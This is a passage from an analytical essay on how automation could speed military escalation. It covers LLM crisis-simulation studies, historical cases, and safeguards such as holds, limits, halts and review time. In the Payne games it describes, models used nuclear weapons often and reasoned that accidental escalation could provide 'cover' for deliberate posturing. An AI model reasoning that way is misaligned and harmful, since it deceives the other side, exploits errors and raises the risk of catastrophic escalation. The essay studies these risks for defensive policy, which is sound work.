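Markets also have a stabilising force, because low prices attract buyers. Damage in war gives both sides a reason to stop but also a reason to retaliate. Outsiders can sometimes break the cycle, though much more slowly than buyers do in a market. The Forge describes one such cycle on 10 February 2018. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles shot down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences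 and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened.

The comparison also understates the danger in one respect. Traders on 6 May could lose only money, and unsure firms could withdraw from the market. An armed force that suspects its data are wrong can't leave a battle so easily, since staying passive may mean losing its aircraft on the ground. The crash shows that normal programs can drive one another into an extreme result within minutes, but it can't be used to estimate R for a war.

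### Crises played by language models

Since there has been no known war between automated forces, researchers have let language models play the leaders in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight nations over 14 days and chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and some suddenly turned to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model whose developer had not trained it on human feedback, was the worst. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

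Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple instructions could reduce this tendency. They ran the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and gave each nation an *escalation score* by adding up points for its actions, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. They changed either the prompt or the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, and ran every version ten times.

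| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation before acting lowered the score more than giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which lowered it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, and the reductions are large.

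However, the same model played all eight nations, and every nation received the changed instructions. The results therefore apply to a conflict in which all sides have told their software to be careful, and they offer little evidence about how a careful system would fare against an aggressive one. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether nations achieved their goals, so it can't distinguish skilful restraint from giving in. Even with the de-escalation instruction, scores rose during the game, reaching an average of 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 without it. Nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation per simulation to none, but that is a drop from about six across the ten runs, and a few unlucky runs could have produced all six.

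In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had much newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's move. Each side then announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

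The games also included errors. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of its games, counting both sides when a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
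|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. In one, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, one in each case, and an accident turned each choice into all-out war. Those two outcomes required an error, but the error had such a large effect because the model had already escalated close to all-out war. The same accident early in a crisis would have had much smaller effects.

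In the passages Payne quotes, the models reason mainly about how to use accidents to their advantage, rather than how to explain them to the opponent. Claude wrote that an accidental escalation "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2 described one as a chance to look unpredictable. An opponent that expects such reasoning would be right to distrust a claim that an attack was accidental, even when the claim is true.

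Payne found little de-escalation. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which the next move is known, and after only 18% of those that had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

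The 25% doesn't show how many additional hostile acts a nuclear action provoked, because both sides had to move on every turn and chose without seeing the other's move. It therefore doesn't imply an R of about 0.75.

### What the games can show

The games are most useful for showing how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its situation. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation, on a scale that ends at 1,000, was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. A buyer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the results can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

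That matters for tempo, since deadlines come more often in a faster conflict. But a deadline in these games was a known turn at which the losing side would lose for good, which is harsher pressure than having only a few seconds to react.

The games are weaker evidence of how often real systems would escalate. The prompts described one leader as tolerant of risk, and some told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Losing a simulated city also has no consequences for a model. Payne did not have people play the same games, so the high rate of nuclear use may partly come from the design of the games. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive, but those models were older.

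Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that asked seven models questions about 400 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Because results differ this much between models, roles and settings, no single game can supply a value of R for AI in general. An armed force could still use such games to compare versions of its own system under the same conditions before trusting one.

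### The sceptical case

History gives reason to doubt that errors often lead to war. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that provocative incidents can intensify a crisis but truly inadvertent wars are rare. Few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, and leaders often show restraint. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, go further and say that a military mishap might serve as a pretext for war but not as its cause.

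The general argument for this is that fighting is ruinous for both sides, which gives them strong incentives to contain it. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* adds that analysts misjudge rivals when they study only the disputes that led to war. Between states, R, the average number of replies a hostile act provokes, has usually been below one, or there would have been many more wars.

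Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, however, considers an accidental conflict the most likely danger over Taiwan, according to StratNews Global's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait*. He argues that policy can deter a deliberate war but can't easily remove the risk of miscalculation. This is partly compatible with the sceptics' view, since an accidental war could be the most likely kind and still be unlikely.

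The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* compares incidents to sparks in a forest. Most sparks start no fire, and whether one does often depends on the weather. If R is 0.3 in calm years and 1.2 in a crisis, leaders can learn little about the next crisis from a long record of harmless incidents in calm years. According to the article, participants in war exercises are repeatedly surprised at how easily small sparks lead to large wars. Exercises may exaggerate the risk, because players learn little from a scenario in which nothing happens.

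Uncrewed weapons may lower R, since a state that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) tested this by having national security professionals respond to the shootdown of a US military aircraft. Participants were randomly assigned to learn that the aircraft was a drone or that it had a crew, and the scenarios were otherwise identical. The games supported the idea that losing a drone leads to more restraint. The published version (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) adds a survey experiment as a check. In both versions, the loss is imagined and a person still decides how to respond.

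Drones may also make conflict between states more frequent but less intense, as Lin-Greenberg argues in the abstract for a CISAC talk, *Game of Drones*. Whether this is safer overall depends on the size of both effects. If using drones doubled the number of incidents but lowered R from 0.8 to 0.5, hostile acts would fall by a fifth. If it tripled the number of incidents and lowered R by the same amount, hostile acts would rise by a fifth.

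Iran's destruction of a US Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019 is the best-known real case. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. But according to The Forge, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States still responded, but with cyberattacks on Iranian radar sites and missile batteries, which were milder than the planned strike.

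The Cold War is the sceptics' strongest evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in many wars without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to the hours that leaders had to make decisions, but also to other conditions. The two governments could talk to each other, each recognised the other's nuclear red lines, and they had enough distance from the forces they supported to hold them back or deny responsibility. Kempkey and colleagues describe the management of the risk of direct war as successful but "sometimes barely successful".

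### Which forms of restraint survive automation

If software had been authorised to retaliate at once in 2019, the president would not have had an hour to change his mind and cancel the strike. The historical rarity of accidental war is also much weaker evidence about automated forces, because nearly all of that record comes from conflicts in which people decided whether to reply. It is evidence about R for human governments and military staffs, and nobody has measured R for two automated forces.

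Automation does not have to be aggressive, however. A program can follow a rule never to answer the loss of a drone with an attack on people, and anger won't make it break the rule. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that even a short instruction can change how a language model responds. The restraint that follows from losing only machines could also survive, but somebody would have to write it into the rules, and the software would have to recognise reliably that an aircraft had no crew.

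Leaders might also program their systems to retaliate automatically. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which states build red lines into their drone fleets and tighten them to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers an automatic attack, which crosses another line, and leaders find it difficult to stop the exchange without looking weak. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but the incentive it describes is real. Schelling and later strategists valued commitments that leaders can't easily take back, because opponents are more likely to believe them. Automatic retaliation is such a commitment, and it is just as binding when the original attack was a mistake.

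The conditions that Kempkey and colleagues list include recognised red lines, direct communication, and distance between the great powers and their allies. Red lines could survive if both sides built them into their software in the same way. Direct communication would still help leaders end an exchange that lasted hours, but would come too late in one that lasted minutes. If the great powers supplied the software that chose their allies' replies, they would find it harder to deny responsibility, which would reduce the distance between them and their allies.

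One cautious side may be enough to keep an exchange from growing. Suppose side A answers each hostile act with an average of 1.5 acts and side B answers with 0.5. Every two rounds, the number of acts is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so the exchange dies out. A mistaken attack by A would lead to an average of six hostile acts, including the first. If B also automated its replies and answered with more than 0.67 acts on average, the exchange would grow. Each side can measure its own average in exercises by feeding simulated attacks to its system and counting the replies, but it can only guess the other's.

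Caution is a disadvantage if the opponent learns to exploit it. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and followed through, and it lost all four games against the other models. Claude's notes on these games describe the opponent's repeated de-escalation as a weakness. A side that rarely retaliates keeps mistakes from spreading, but it may also encourage deliberate attacks. Software that can't tell a mistake from a deliberate attack has to treat both the same way.

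## Delays, limits and stopping rules, and what they cost

An armed force can reduce the harm from errors without making its systems more accurate. It can delay actions, check them against different records, limit how many a system may take, halt systems that behave abnormally, or give reviewers more time. Each measure changes a different quantity in the calculation and reduces speed or firepower.

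| Measure | What it changes | Main military cost | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before an irreversible act | More chances to correct (k) | Mobile targets escape | Yes for most attacks, rarely for defence |
| Limit on area, time or number of attacks | Fewer decisions (N) | An opponent can overwhelm a limited system | Yes, if the opponent doesn't know the limit |
| Check against independent data | Fewer errors that every check misses (β) | Collecting and connecting the data | Yes |
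| Automatic halt | Fewer replies to each hostile act (R) | An opponent can provoke a halt | Partly |
| Longer human review | Higher catch rate (c) | Part of the speed gained | Yes, unless the faster side wins |

### Delays before an irreversible act

In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in tempo raised uncorrected errors per hour 36-fold. Suppose the average error used to become irreversible after an hour and now does so after six minutes. If the staff holds every action for 54 minutes and still checks each one at the old rate, uncorrected errors per hour return to their old level. The force still acts ten times as often as before, but each action starts almost an hour later, and the force needs ten times as many reviewers.

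Delaying a strike matters more when the target can move. If mobile launchers stay in one place for two hours on average, a 54-minute hold lets 36% of them get away. If they stay for a day on average, 4% get away. A building stays where it is, so a hold matters little unless the strike has to coincide with others. A day's delay would not have put the school in Minab out of reach.

A force can also commit in stages, taking reversible steps first and requiring a new decision before an irreversible one. The ship operation of 2026 worked this way in practice, since officials found the chatbot's mistake after the aircraft had taken off but before anyone boarded. However, the opponent may see the early stages and react to them.

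A hold also fails if nobody uses the time, or if hurried officials can waive it. US policy on some weapons now treats delay as a danger. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum on equipment for stopping drones. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This is reasonable for troops under drone attack, and the memorandum covers approval of equipment, not decisions to fire. But to protect a hold on strikes, the Pentagon would instead need to require an explanation from anyone who shortens it.

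Missile defence can't use long holds, but a nuclear state that trusts its weapons to survive an attack can do so alone.

### Limits on area, time and number

A limit on the number of attacks helps most when errors repeat. If 50 drones share the same faulty software and carry eight munitions each, they could make up to 400 wrong attacks. If each drone has to ask an operator after two attacks, they make at most 100 before a person reviews them. A limit of ten for the whole group would stop them sooner, but the drones would have to keep a shared count, and an opponent could jam their communications. Commanders could avoid the need for a shared count by dividing the ten attacks among a few drones in advance.

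Limits on area and time keep a system close to the conditions its commander planned for. A road that carried only military traffic at dawn may be full of refugees by noon, and a drone launched then with a one-hour limit is less likely to encounter them.

A limit may do little harm if it makes a staff drop its weakest targets. If a third of the errors are in the weakest tenth of a target list, leaving out that tenth removes them. Limits can do much more harm in defence. If a missile battery's crew has to stop and ask for permission after 20 shots, an opponent can send 20 cheap decoys followed by a real missile. A limit also has to be able to stop the system, which the one at Knight Capital could not do.

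### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

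The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum number of attacks, although a commander could presumably add one among the other "operational constraints" it mentions.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. The weapons need a second approval before use in the field, with a different under secretary replacing one of the first two. A new version needs a new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. This rule helps prevent tail errors, because a good record in one setting does not automatically carry over to another. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals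 in urgent cases.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. They include systems that, under an operator's supervision, defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. These systems may select equipment as targets, but not people. The exemption makes military sense because delays and limits would do the most harm in these defenses, but it also covers some of the weapons that leave people the least time to decide.

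The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, where software acts fastest, or to systems that are not weapons, such as the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system would require a new definition.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. According to CSIS, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for rapid adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the update shortened testing or weakened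 human judgement.

The deadline passed in early September. No updated text seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. In November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still using the directive's language, telling a conference, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level," according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

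### Checks that use different records

When every check relies on the same records, adding checks soon stops helping. In the earlier comparison, when all checks missed the same 10% of errors, the automated system with three checks let through 0.43 errors a day and the staff let through 0.27. A fourth check that uses separate evidence and catches 60% of the remaining errors would lower the system's figure to 0.17.

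A force can do this alone, and its opponent does not need to know. It takes money, analysts' time and sometimes minutes of waiting for a second sensor. Palantir's re-checks after Minab may be an example.

Two sources can lose their independence without anyone noticing, for example when one agency copies entries from another's database. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to use data sources that relevant personnel can audit, which would let them trace where each entry came from.

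### Halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges have more experience with automatic halts than armed forces do. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted rules that stop all share trading when the market falls too far. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index now pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens shortly before the close, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts occurred on four days in March 2020. In the crash of May 2010, prices recovered after a five-second pause in one futures contract, and regulators later added pauses for single stocks. Trading in a stock now stops for at least five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds.

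On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges imposed more than 1,000 of these single-stock pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single stock. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading both. That morning some of the holdings were paused or had not yet opened, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped buying. Some funds then fell much further than the shares they held. If a fund resumed trading at a poor price, its recovery could push it out of its band and cause another pause. The S&P 500 fell about 5%, too little to trigger the market-wide halt.

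Military systems could fail in a similar way. Suppose each radar and missile battery in a network has its own halt rule. A radar that stops because its readings look strange may leave three batteries without the data they need, which could make their readings look strange and trigger their halt rules too. Closely connected systems should therefore coordinate their halts, or each should have a backup source of data.

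Halts can also hasten the crisis they are meant to prevent. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market after a 7% fall. The index fell 5% that day, and within minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7%. Three days later the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and regulators dropped the rule. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. A commander who knows that the force's weapons will stop after a certain number of shots may likewise use them sooner.

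### Halts in a conflict

One side can stop a runaway exchange on its own if its opponent only replies to attacks. Suppose each hostile act provokes an average of 1.5 replies, and side A starts the exchange by mistake. If A's software halts after A's third round of fire, side B replies once more and the exchange ends, after about 21 acts on average. Without the halt, each round would on average be larger than the last.

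The halt doesn't help A if B is attacking deliberately. B could even provoke a halt and then attack while A's weapons are stopped. The software also has to distinguish abnormal activity from heavy fighting. If a system normally fires ten times an hour, with random variation, a rule that stops it after more than 20 shots in an hour would cause a needless halt about once in 26 days. But a raid that required 40 shots in an hour would trigger the halt almost every time.

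Halting only some functions would be safer. Software could stop all attacks on the opponent's territory but keep intercepting missiles that are about to hit. This would keep the force protected, and intercepting a missile rarely gives the other side a reason to retaliate. Defensive systems would still need their own safeguards because they could shoot down an airliner by mistake.

Armed forces can't rely on software companies to stop a faulty system either. Under NSPM-11, contracts or other means must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The rule is understandable, because a company might have commercial or political reasons to interfere in a war. But it leaves the armed forces to build, test and operate any means of halting a system themselves.

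### Using saved time for review

Suppose a staff spends 60 minutes on each target, 50 to assemble the evidence and 10 to review it. Software then cuts the first part to 10 minutes. The staff can use the time it saves in two ways:

| | Minutes to assemble | Minutes to review | Targets per day | Errors that reviewers miss | Uncorrected errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 10 | 1× | 10% | 1× |
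| Same review time | 10 | 10 | 3× | 10% | 3× |
| Twice the review time | 10 | 20 | 2× | 1% | 0.2× |

The miss rates come from Swain and Guttmann's curve for control-room crews and are only rough. The figures also assume the software makes as many errors per target as the staff did. On these figures, a staff that uses part of its gain for review can double its output and let through a fifth as many errors, but it gives up a third of the output it could otherwise have had.

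A staff can decide this alone, but it may lose if a faster opponent hits first. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the figure widely given for the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. The 86 seconds assumes that one team handles the strikes one after another. With 20 teams working in parallel, each strike could get about 29 minutes.

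The article proposes using AI as a standing critic that tests every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The software may also determine which options a commander sees, leaving even a careful reviewer only a few to choose from. A critic that uses the same model and records as the targeting system would probably make many of the same errors.

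Extra minutes may achieve little if reviewers only look at the same screen for longer, as in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. They could instead use the time to consider questions that the software is poorly suited to answer. According to War on the Rocks, in British practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. The article gives the example of a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire. Even a perfect identification of the commander would not reveal that the strike could prolong the war.

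Michael told the November conference that US forces rely less on AI to develop targets than on intelligence reports, satellite pictures and other human work, which is a reason to doubt how much time AI saves at present. His statement is hard to reconcile with reports that Maven prepared target lists in minutes, unless most of the human work on those targets was done long before the war.

### The United States and China

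Some of these measures can be more useful if governments adopt them together. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the last check before a launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which could also cover warning software.

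Each government could keep people in control without the other's consent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the United States had already declared a similar policy in 2022. The joint statement may reassure each government about the other, but it includes no way to verify compliance.

Even this much progress was difficult. At talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to people who attended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

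In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match. The White House wrote "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents".

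The announcement left out details that would determine whether the channel works. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not settle which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The experts VOA interviewed mostly discussed accidents and cyberattacks, not clashes between armed forces.

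The channel still seemed to be under construction in mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. It also reports him saying that the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as in development. There is no public sign that either government has used it.

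If timely warnings over the channel persuaded the other side half the time, they would halve the cascade ratio, as recognising half of the mistakes did in the earlier example. But a telephone call can't arrive in time if software replies within a second, so the channel would be much more useful if both sides also held their automatic replies for a few minutes. A government could also falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and each such lie would make later warnings less believable.

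### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. The proposal is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. Under the 1972 agreement, ships keep clear of each other to avoid collisions, signal their intentions, and do not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Officers from the two navies also meet regularly to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or how they could fight in a war.

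An agreement on autonomous systems could similarly set a minimum distance between uncrewed and crewed vessels, a signal showing that a vessel is steering itself, or a procedure for returning a drone that strays across a border. The article suggests building on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. These rules would mainly reduce the number of incidents. Regular meetings might also lower R by helping each side recognise the other's malfunctions.

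Limits on speed would be much harder to agree on because they are hard to verify. A sailor can see an aimed gun, but outsiders can't see whether a program is set to wait five minutes before firing back. If a battery fires back within a second, its opponent can infer that no person approved the shot, but after five minutes, a person may have approved it or a timer may have run out. Violations might therefore be discovered only in a clash, and even then only some of them would be. A government could also remove the delay with a software update on the first day of a war.

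Inspectors could in theory examine the software, but a state that showed an opponent its air-defence code would also reveal how to defeat the system. After an incident, the two sides could exchange records of what their systems had detected and done. These might be easier to share than code, though either side could alter them.

Governments also disagree about what the rules should cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. In November 2026, the countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years working out an accord on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, they did not commit to negotiating a binding treaty, and the United States had proposed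 five more years of work on a non-binding agreement.

An agreement about visible conduct avoids part of this problem. Two navies that disagree about whether a vessel counts as autonomous can still agree that no vessel should come within a certain distance of a crewed ship, and either navy can measure whether one did.
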